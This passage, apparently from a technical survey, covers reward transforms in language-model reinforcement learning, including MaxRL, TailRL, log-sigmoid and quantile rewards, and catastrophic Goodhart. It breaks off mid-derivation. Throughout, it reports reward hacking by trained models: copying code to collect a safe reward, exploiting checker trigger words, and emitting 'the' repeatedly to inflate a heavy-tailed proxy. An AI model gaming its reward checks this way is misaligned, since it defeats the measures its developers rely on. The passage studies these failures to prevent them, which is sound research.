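- **Harder mathematics.** Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 problems with 16 answers to each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO.

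GRPO often lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes to below the base model's level. In the Qwen3 tests, MaxRL beat both the base model and GRPO on this measure in seven of eight comparisons. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses mainly to questions with p far below 1/N, where most groups contain no accepted answer to learn from. MaxRL can't learn from those groups either. The *SERA* method (2026) addresses this by sampling more answers to the hardest questions and fewer to the rest.

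Hou found almost no difference between such variants in a smaller test on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Four versions, including MaxRL and Dr. GRPO, ended with average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%, and repeated runs of the same version differed by up to 1.8 points. But these runs lasted 80 steps, which is less than half of one pass through the training questions. In the experiment by Tajwar and colleagues, MaxRL's advantage on school mathematics appeared only after about 30 passes, so the two results are compatible.

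Researchers also disagree about whether the logarithm has a special justification. Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective, as it is in supervised learning. Davis and Recht had argued earlier that ln p is a natural likelihood only if a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues meet that condition by treating the final answer as the outcome and the reasoning before it as a hidden step. If a question has many acceptable final answers, as most programming tasks do, only its results can justify using the logarithm.

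### Scores between right and wrong

Many tasks allow partial success, so their rewards are not limited to 0 and 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to scores between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold τ as a separate right-or-wrong test. The average score equals the area under the curve of P(U > τ), the probability that the score U exceeds τ. The paper's method, TailRL, instead maximises the area under ln P(U > τ), which gives more weight to thresholds that the model rarely exceeds. If the only scores are 0 and 1, TailRL is the same as MaxRL.

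TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the sampled answers that exceed it. If four answers score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the top three share the 0.5 of credit for thresholds below 0.5, so each gets about 0.17. The best answer also gets all of the remaining 0.5, for a total of about 0.67, which is four times the credit of a middle answer for twice the score.

TailRL is not invariant under a monotone transform f of the scores. Stretching the top of the scale widens the range of high thresholds, so they count for more. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others is exactly equivalent to applying a monotone transform to the scores first. They weight all thresholds equally, so the result depends on the scale the reward designer happened to choose.

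One experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up slow C++ programs. The reward was the rewritten program's speed-up factor if it passed every test, and 0 otherwise. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which reliably gave a reward of 1. The model trained with TailRL made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original program, which the other two models never beat. GRPO and RLOO are designed to maximise the mean reward, but TailRL achieved a higher mean, so they had settled on a poor solution that better exploration could have avoided.

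TailRL's advantage was greatest where high scores were possible but rare. Before training on a maze task, the share of first attempts that found a shortest path ranged from about 1% down to 0.01%. TailRL learned reliably from the lowest starting rates, but GRPO and RLOO did not. On a task of clicking the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on one attempt, but TailRL matched RLOO's success rate over 1,024 attempts in 8 attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

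These results depend on the high scores being genuine. In the programming task, the researchers measured speed with a simulator so that timing noise could not produce false improvements. If the rarest high scores came from errors in the metric, TailRL would give those errors extra credit too.

### Accepted answers that differ in value

A right-or-wrong reward contains no information about which accepted answers are better. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model earns an average reward of 1 whether it always gives the same accepted answer or spreads its answers over all the accepted ones. Neither f nor h can separate these two cases, because every accepted answer has the same U and p is the same in both.

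Suppose the checker in the three-answer example accepts both good answers and exploits. A model that gives only good answers (V = 1) and one that gives only exploits (V = −1) then both have p = 1. Where a trained model ends up between these extremes depends on the training process.

A KL penalty singles out one of these models. Dymetman proves that, as β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches the base model with all rejected answers removed and the proportions among accepted answers unchanged. In the three-answer example, exploits would make up 1 in 101 answers and V would be 0.98, which is close to the best possible result, but only because exploits were rare in the base model.

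The guarantee holds only if the model can represent this filtered distribution. Otherwise, a small β can favour a much narrower distribution. In Dymetman's example, the checker accepts three of five possible answers. One candidate model gives accepted answers 93% of the time, in the same proportions as the base model. Another gives them 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second model scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, because its extra 5 points of accuracy then outweigh its larger KL penalty. Losing variety in this way also lowers pass@k if the model settles on a wrong answer to some questions.

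### When the checker accepts wrong answers

When a checker makes mistakes, p is the probability that it accepts an answer, which can differ from the probability c that the answer is correct. Suppose a checker reverses each verdict at random 10% of the time, so that p = 0.1 + 0.8c. The average step is h′(p)∇p, which equals 0.8h′(p)∇c, so it still points towards correct answers. But p can't fall below 0.1, which keeps it out of the range near 0 where h is steep. For a question with c = 0.01, the weight on an increase in c falls from 100 to 7.4 with the logarithm, and from 10 to 2.6 with GRPO. Random false passes therefore reduce the weight that training gives to hard questions.

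Experiments suggest that training tolerates wrong verdicts from the checker well. In two runs by Hou with 10% of verdicts reversed, GRPO achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement it achieved with a correct checker. Using the same faulty checker to select the best of 32 answers achieved only 57% of the possible gain. Training averages the errors over many answers, so a single wrong verdict matters less than it does when selecting one answer.

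Accepting incorrect answers seems to do more damage than rejecting correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8%, while accepting 10% of incorrect answers lowered it to 46.8%.

Real checkers often make the same mistake every time, and such errors don't average out. Suppose a model never solves a certain question, but 1% of its answers contain a flaw that the checker always misses. Every accepted answer is then wrong, but training still makes such answers more likely, with a weight of 1 under REINFORCE, 10 under GRPO and 100 with the logarithm. If a false pass is the only pass in a group of 16 answers, it gets more weight than an accepted answer gets when half the group passes. The ratio is 1.9 under REINFORCE with the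 group's mean subtracted, 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL.

This magnification is an inference from the formulas, and none of the experiments described here varied h while keeping the same repeated error. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, but that no theory yet covers errors a model can learn to exploit under this kind of training.

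The closest experiment found little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests and once with a much larger set that caught more mistakes. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points less accurate on new tasks, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The share of false passes did not grow over 400 steps, although nearly half of the supposed false passes turned out to be wrong programs. Larger models or longer training might behave differently.

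Other false passes, including some gained by deliberately cheating on tests, have caused training to collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how much the word raised the chance of a pass. When the word earned a pass only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

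## Reshaping a learned reward before training a language model

A program can't check whether advice is sensible or a summary is clear. For such tasks, developers train a language model on a reward model's score U, which can take many values instead of just 0 and 1. A strictly increasing transform f of this score need not be affine, so it can change the model that training produces. Researchers have proposed several such transforms, some to reduce reward hacking and others to suit how people will use the model.

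### The best model under a KL penalty

For each question, training maximises the average of U minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. If the base model gives answer x with probability π₀(x), the best model gives it with probability

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) e^(U(x)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a short proof:

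1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z.
2. Substituting this for U turns the objective for any model π into β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*.
3. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only maximiser.

Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((U(a) − U(b))/β).

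The result therefore depends on the gaps between scores, and a nonlinear f changes some of these gaps more than others.

The table applies the formula to the three-answer example, where f leaves scores up to 2 unchanged and lowers the exploits' score from 20 to 3.

| β | Exploits, trained on U | Average V | Exploits, trained on f(U) | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.1% | 0.12 |
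| 1 | over 99.9% | −1.00 | 1.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | −1.00 | 6.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −1.00 | 99.5% | −0.99 |

With raw scores, a penalty strong enough to keep exploits rare also keeps good answers rare. The best possible V is 0.11 with U and 0.76 with f(U), the same as under soft best-of-N. But exploits still have the highest score under f(U), so they dominate the output as β approaches zero.

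*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if the reward ranks all answers as V does, the best model under a KL penalty has a higher average V than the base model. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(f(U)/β) and then normalises, so if this multiplier rises with V, probability moves towards better answers. Every strictly increasing f preserves U's ranking, so the choice of f affects only the size of the improvement. The guarantee doesn't apply to the three-answer example, because U ranks the exploits first.

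Changing the penalty can have the same effect as changing the reward. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so developers get a different penalty if they measure how far the base model is from the new one instead of the reverse. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this reversal leads to the same best model as keeping the usual penalty and applying a particular strictly increasing transform that stretches the top of the reward scale. So developers cannot choose a neutral scale for U without also considering the penalty.

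### Scores without a zero point

Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same question, and fit U so that

the probability that a beats b = σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A gap of 0 means people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 2 means they choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

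The comparisons determine the gaps between scores but not the zero point. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one question changes none of the predicted choices, and the constant can differ from question to question. The constant cancels in the KL-regularised optimum when training uses raw scores, but it matters when the scores first go through a nonlinear transform. For example, scores of 0 and 2 describe the same preference as scores of 100 and 102. But ln σ(U) turns the first pair into −0.69 and −0.13 and the second into two numbers that are almost exactly zero, so only the first pair would still affect training.

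Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same question solves this problem, because the unknown constant cancels. The reference score then determines where the transform starts to compress rewards.

The gap between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores also measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone would choose a letter without a spelling mistake over the same letter with one, so the gap would be large, although the improvement is small.

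### The logarithm of a win probability

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive a transform from the explicit aim of making the trained model behave as the base model would if someone kept only its good answers.

1. By Bayes' rule, the base model's good answers have probabilities proportional to π₀(x) × P(good | x). Raising P(good | x) to the power 1/β makes the selection stricter or looser.
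2. Training on f(U) with a KL penalty gives probabilities proportional to π₀(x) e^(f(U(x))/β). The two expressions match if f(U(x)) = ln P(good | x).
3. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer with score U_ref. In the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(U(x) − U_ref).

The transform is therefore

f(U) = ln σ(U − U_ref).

The transformation is strictly increasing. It is almost a straight line with slope 1 for rewards far below the reference, and almost flat for rewards far above it. If 1/β is a whole number, the trained model behaves as if each answer had to beat the reference 1/β times in a row, so β = 0.1 corresponds to ten wins.

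Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, so their odds of winning are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to its odds, and the second answer's factor is about 10 times the first's. With the transform, the factor is proportional to the win rate, and the second answer's is only 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01 times the first's. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and that a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The transform changes little at low win rates. Moving from a 1% to a 10% win rate multiplies an answer's relative probability by 11 with raw scores and by 10 with transformed ones.

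The default U_ref is the 85th percentile of the base model's scores for each question. In the three-answer example, the answer at that percentile is ordinary, so U_ref is 0. The transform then reduces the exploits' lead over good answers from 18 to 0.13, but the good answers' lead over ordinary ones only from 2 to 0.57. With the best β, about 0.09, the average V is 0.91. If a good answer is the reference instead, U_ref is 2 and the best average V falls to 0.77, because the scale starts to flatten at a higher score. A very weak penalty is unsafe with either reference. With U_ref = 0 and β = 0.01, exploits outnumber good answers by more than 3,000 to one.

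### Transforming several rewards before adding them

Developers often want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each quality. They usually combine the models by adding their scores, perhaps with different weights. Transforming the scores before adding them can change how the answers rank.

Wang and colleagues compare two answers, here called A and B, by how often each beats a reference on two qualities:

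| Answer | First win rate | Second win rate | Product of the odds | Product of the win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| B | 45% | 99% | 0.82 × 99 = 81 | 0.45 |

Adding raw Bradley–Terry scores amounts to multiplying odds, so A and B tie. Adding log-sigmoid scores amounts to multiplying win rates, and A leads by 1.8 to 1. If B's second win rate were 99.5%, B would lead by about 2 to 1 on raw scores but still trail on transformed ones, so best-of-N would also pick a different answer depending on which scores were added. The two-line proof still holds, because it covers a strictly increasing transform of the total score. Here f applies to each part of the total, and the new total is not a function of the old one. If one answer is better than another on every quality, it still gets the higher total with either method.

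The product of the win rates is the probability that an answer is good in both respects if the two judgements are independent for a given answer. This assumption may fail, for example when a judge who finds an answer rude rates it both less helpful and more harmful.

*Two is better than one* (2026) combines rewards by turning each into a z-score within a group of answers and then adding them. Adding the rewards first gave the one with the larger scale roughly ten times as much influence on training, and accuracy fell. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses the same method for an image generator, with one reward for people's preferences and one for following the instructions. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while training on the combination raised both. Z-scores prevent a reward from dominating merely because of its units, but within a group they are an affine change, so a very high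 score on one quality can still make up for a poor score on another. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks recommendations, instead takes a weighted geometric mean of rescaled scores, so one low value pulls down the whole result, as with log-sigmoid scores.

### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their transform on Anthropic's collections of human comparisons, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each collection to train reward models with 220 million parameters and the other half to train PaLM-2-XXS, a small language model from Google. They trained the language model for 20,000 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated this with many values of β.

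Two other models judged the results. One was a larger reward model that was trained on the same human comparisons but was not used to train the language model. An answer won on helpfulness if this judge scored it higher than 85% of the base model's answers, and on harmlessness if it scored it higher than 95% of them. The other judge was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared answers from the trained and base models in both orders, eight times each, and decided by majority vote. Under both judges, training on transformed scores gave a higher win rate than training on raw scores at every KL divergence from the base model.

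The transform also made two shortcuts less common. Models trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to answer in lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. At a similar KL divergence, answers from models trained on transformed scores received fewer extremely high or very low scores than answers from models trained on raw scores.

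Both parts of the transform were necessary. Subtracting a reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for π* predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse.

When both qualities were optimised together, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the base model's median on each. Summing the transformed scores worked better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in PPO training and in best-of-N with up to 191 answers. There was little reward hacking to prevent in best-of-N or in PPO at low KL divergence, so the improvement there probably came from the change in ranking.

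These 2024 results come from models that were small even then, and no people judged the trained models. The larger reward model may also share some errors with the smaller ones, since they all learned from the same data.

### A later test with a weaker result

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared the log-sigmoid with several alternatives, including their own, σ(U − U_ref). This is the probability of beating the reference, rather than the logarithm of that probability. It lies between 0 and 1, so it flattens at both ends.

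They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with PPO on about 33,000 examples and a very small β of 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 judged its answers against those of the starting model. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, and the starting model would score 50%.

| Score used in training | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Z-score, using a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
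| Score cut off at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of U − U_ref | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of U − U_ref | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse that raw scores caused, but left the model no better than before training. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 result, because Wang and colleagues compared models at the same KL divergence, while Fu and colleagues compared them after the same amount of training with the same β. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is an affine change at any given moment, so its success can't come from changing the reward's shape. Dividing scores by a range of, say, 10 makes the penalty at a given β ten times as strong relative to the reward, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the effective strength of the penalty. In the same study, raising β from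 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also reduced reward hacking.

The bound on the sigmoid can't protect the final optimum either. If scores lie between 0 and 1, training can still change the odds between two answers by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is e^200 when β = 0.005. The benefit must come largely from how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic and already converts rewards to z-scores.

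The researchers repeated the comparison with four base models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. With raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama 3.1 8B's also collapsed. With the sigmoid, Gemma2-9B remained stable and Llama 3.1 8B kept its win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either score. As a check, two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons. They preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, though each agreed with GPT-5-nano on only about three-quarters of the comparisons.

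The sigmoid barely raised the peak win rate during training. Its main advantage was keeping the win rate high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. In the three-answer example, by contrast, compression raises the best possible V. The difference suggests that the models in the training experiments improved a lot before they found the exploits.

### Training on quantiles

The transforms above still depend on the reward model's scale. Replacing each score with its quantile u among the base model's answers to the same question removes this dependence. The best model then gives each answer x a probability proportional to π₀(x) e^(u(x)/β).

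Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles mainly because they make Z easy to calculate. If one knows Z, the formula for π* gives a target probability for every single answer, and a model can learn these targets from stored answers. With raw scores, Z is the average of e^(U/β) over the base model's answers, and a few very high scores dominate this average. If scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ answers. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

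Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

The resulting model resembles best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. In the three-answer example, the best V is about 0.90, the same as for soft best-of-N with quantiles, under the same assumption about ties. With β = 0.1, exploits make up about 1% of the answers, compared with nearly all of them with raw scores, but if β is much smaller, exploits make up most of the answers.

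Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Matrenok and colleagues compared their method with three others, training 225 models with each. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, the best quantile-trained model had a length-corrected win rate of 50.6% with one training set, against 49.2% for the best competitor, and 49.8% with another, against 47.0%. The method had almost no advantage with Mistral 7B. On programming problems, the Llama model's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average after training on quantiles, against 30.2% for the best alternative and 20.9% before training.

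These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the quantiles, because the methods also differ in what they learn from. For example, DPO learns only which of two answers is better. The estimated quantiles were also very coarse. The best chat models used only one or three reference answers per question. With a single reference, the estimate is 1 if an answer scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise.

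### Fitting the transform to how people use the model

Compressing high scores can be the wrong choice when a program will draw several answers from the trained model and keep the best, because occasional excellent answers are then worth more than reliably decent ones. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove in *InfAlign* that for any such procedure there is a transformed reward with which ordinary KL-penalised training produces the best model. The best model is the one that maximises win rate minus the KL penalty, where win rate is measured against the base model with both models using the procedure.

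The ideal transform depends on the model it produces, so both have to be solved for together. Balashankar and colleagues therefore use a simpler recipe. They convert scores to quantiles, as above, then apply an exponential. For best-of-4 they use e^(10u), where the top tenth of answers takes up 63% of the range. For protection against an attacker who tries several times and keeps the most harmful answer, they use −e^(−10u), where the bottom tenth takes up 63%. Both functions increase with u, but they put the most weight on improvements at opposite ends of the ranking. Because the recipe starts from quantiles, it gives the same result for U and f(U).

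They tested it on PaLM-2 S, estimating quantiles from 100 answers per question. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the results and matched human preferences about 77% of the time. Compared with the best competing method, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries of Reddit posts, and the worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5% higher for harmlessness.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar result for the average score of the best of k answers. The equivalent transform has slope kF^(k−1) at each score, where F is the share of the trained model's answers that score no higher. With k = 4, an extra point raises the transformed score eight times as much at the top of the distribution as at the median. In the three-answer example, stretching the top scores this way would favour exploits even more.

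### A threshold reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward r between 0 and a limit B, and the language model responds with the distribution over outputs that maximises average reward minus a KL penalty. The developer's goal is for that distribution to have the highest possible average U, where U stands in for what users want.

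In their first example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on these values raises the neutral share to only 23%, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. With only two answers, every increasing transform is affine, and this one has the same effect as dividing β by 3. There must be at least three different scores for a transform to do something that changing β can't.

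For the general case, they prove that the best reward is a threshold that gives B to every answer with U above a cut-off and 0 to every answer below it. A small increase in r(x) changes the average U at the rate π(x)(U(x) − m)/β, where m is the current average. The average is therefore highest when every above-average answer gets the maximum reward and every below-average answer gets zero. The cut-off must equal the average U of the resulting model, and the developer can estimate it from a sample of the base model's answers. This transform is only weakly increasing, because it creates ties on each side of the cut-off.

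These ties can discourage or encourage exploits, depending on where the cut-off falls. In the three-answer example, if B/β is just below 4.6, the cut-off is just below 2, so good answers and exploits receive the same reward and the average V is 0.90. If B/β is just above 4.6, the cut-off moves just above 2, only exploits receive the reward, and the average V drops to about 0. The average U barely changes, so a developer who watches U would not notice the drop in V.

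In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues smooth the threshold into a sigmoid, B × σ(α(U − m)), where α sets the steepness. They used it to steer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct word by word without retraining them. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts in each setting. On average, it rated answers steered by the sigmoid as good as or better than those steered by raw scores 66.8% of the time, by scores rescaled by their minimum and maximum 69.6% of the time, and by z-scores 66.7% of the time. Ties count in the sigmoid's favour, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, and the real advantage is smaller than these figures suggest.

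The position of the threshold seemed to matter. With one of the two steering methods, the average reward was 3.10 for raw scores, 2.96 with a simple cap, 3.18 with a sigmoid centred on the base model's average, and 3.37 with one centred on the calculated threshold. With the other method, the differences were smaller, but the calculated threshold again gave the highest average. These averages come from the same reward model that guided the answers, so they measure U rather than V.

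A developer who has only U can't tell whether a very high score comes from an excellent answer or an exploit. To help distinguish them, He and colleagues compare each image's rank under the reward used in training with its average rank under two other reward models. They apply the KL penalty only to the images whose rank under the training reward most exceeds that average, about 10% of each batch, and report that this was enough to prevent reward hacking in their experiments. The method can only work where the other reward models don't make the same mistake.

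## Rare extreme scores under a penalty for leaving the base model

The formula for the best model under a KL penalty divides by Z, the average of e^(U/β) over the base model's answers. If U is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so for any model there is another with a higher penalised reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by writing the proxy as U = V + error. They prove that a model can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the base model and without improving V. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the term does not imply that V gets worse.

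### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

The proof starts with any heavy-tailed distribution of scores that has a finite mean, shifted so that the mean is zero. Let q be the base model's share of answers that score above a high threshold t. A new distribution raises this share from q to c/t, where c is the desired rise in the average score. The proportions within each group, above and below t, stay the same.

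1. An answer above t scores, on average, more than t points higher than an answer below it. The average score therefore rises by at least t(c/t − q) = c − tq. Since the mean is finite, tq approaches zero as t grows, so the rise approaches c or more.
2. The KL divergence from the base model is at most (c/t) ln(1/q).
3. In a heavy tail, q shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, so ln(1/q) is eventually less than at. The divergence is then less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence approaches zero.

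The table applies this recipe, with c = 10, to a heavy-tailed score that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and to a light-tailed score that exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New share above t | Heavy tail: rise in average | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: rise in average | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
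| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving the threshold further out achieves the same gain with almost no penalty under the heavy tail, but it doesn't help under the light tail, because the extreme answers there become rare as fast as their scores grow.

Kwa and colleagues apply this to language models using two facts: each text can arise in only one way, because a model adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends only on its score. The divergence between the new and original distributions of answers then equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores, and the token probabilities follow from the new answer probabilities.

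If V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence from the base model allows only a small rise in V's average. Multiplying each probability by a factor exponential in V gives the largest rise for a given divergence, and for a light tail that rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution, raising the average by g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2. So a model that reaches its proxy reward with almost no KL divergence has an average V at most negligibly higher than the base model's. This holds even if V and the error are not independent. An earlier forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that if V is heavy-tailed too, its average can fall arbitrarily far.

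Such a model would also be hard to detect. In the last row of the table, only one answer in 100,000 has an extreme score, so someone who read 1,000 answers would have about a 1% chance of seeing one.

### Whether training would find such a model

The theorem shows that these models exist but doesn't show that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case V might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, as some early work on language models did. More extreme exploits raise the average score, but they are rarer in the base model, so producing them as often as milder ones would add divergence. To stay at the target, the model must either exploit less often or let the quality of its answers fall back towards the base model's. Kwa and colleagues argue that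 once the proxy reward is large, giving up quality lowers it less than exploiting less often would, so V probably ends near its original level.

They tested this by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO and a target divergence of 0.5. A reward model served as V, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in the answer. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the answers consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The researchers built the error to be exploitable and note that clipping the reward would have prevented this result.

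### When the error is light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best model's average V grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formula for the best model multiplies each answer's base-model probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(error/β). Since the error is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. Training on U therefore gives the same distribution of V as training on V itself with the same β, but with a larger KL divergence. If V starts with a standard normal distribution, its average becomes 1/β.

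The argument holds only if Z is finite for every β, as it is for a normal distribution. For the light-tailed score in the table, Z is infinite when β is 1 or less, because each extra point of reward then adds no more than one point to the penalty.

It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every value of V. The error has a standard deviation of 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting ever higher scores then stops raising V, because a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent one with none. They state that V approaches 0, but the limit is 1, because mediocre answers with higher V need a smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, removing the error from the best answers turns an unlimited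 gain in V into a small one.

### Selecting only answers above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler optimiser, which draws answers from the base model and keeps only those with U ≥ t. If V and the error are independent, and the error is subexponential with a tail sufficiently heavier than V's, then the average V of the kept answers approaches the base model's average as t rises. Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and it means that when two draws of the error have a very large sum, this is almost always because one of them is very large.

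The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges:

- **Very low V** requires an even larger error to reach t, so these answers contribute almost nothing.
- **Ordinary V** accounts for nearly all the kept answers. The error's tail is so flat near t that a slightly higher V barely improves an answer's chances, so V keeps its original distribution.
- **Moderately high V** needs a large V and a large error at once, which is much less likely than one enormous error.
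- **V close to t** is too rare, because V has the lighter tail.

If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, then V grows without limit as t rises.

In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 draws, with V twice as spread out as the error in most cases. With normal errors, V kept rising as the number of draws grew. With log-normal or Student t errors, V rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the fall began somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above zero.

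### What a bounded reward prevents

Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. An increasing transform such as the logistic function can bound the reward, but other increasing transforms can create the problem. For example, if U is normally distributed, e^U is heavy-tailed, so training on e^U has no best model under any KL penalty.

A bounded reward rules out unlimited gains from a tiny KL divergence from the base model. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality says their average can rise by at most √(KL/2). The model in the table's last row, which changed only 0.001% of its answers, would gain at most 0.00001.

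The bound must apply to each answer's score, not to the average. Suppose training instead maximises the logistic function of the average U, minus a KL penalty. Rare extreme answers can still raise the average U arbitrarily high while adding almost nothing to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues point out that every nearly optimal model then stays close to the base model, with V at its original level.

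But selection above a threshold keeps the same answers after any strictly increasing transform, even a bounded one. If a heavy-tailed error makes V return to the base average under U, the same happens under f(U). The following derivation, which is not in the paper by Kwa and colleagues, extends this to training with a KL penalty.

1. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor w(U) that never falls as U rises, and then divides by the average factor Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the best model trained on f(U), w(U) = e^(f(U)/β).
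2. Think of the factor as a stack of thin layers, one at each height s from 0 up to w(U). The layer at height s covers exactly the answers with w(U) > s, which are the answers above some score threshold.
3. Adding up the layers gives

 π(x) = ∫₀^∞ [P₀(w(U) > s)/Z] × π₀(x | w(U) > s) ds,

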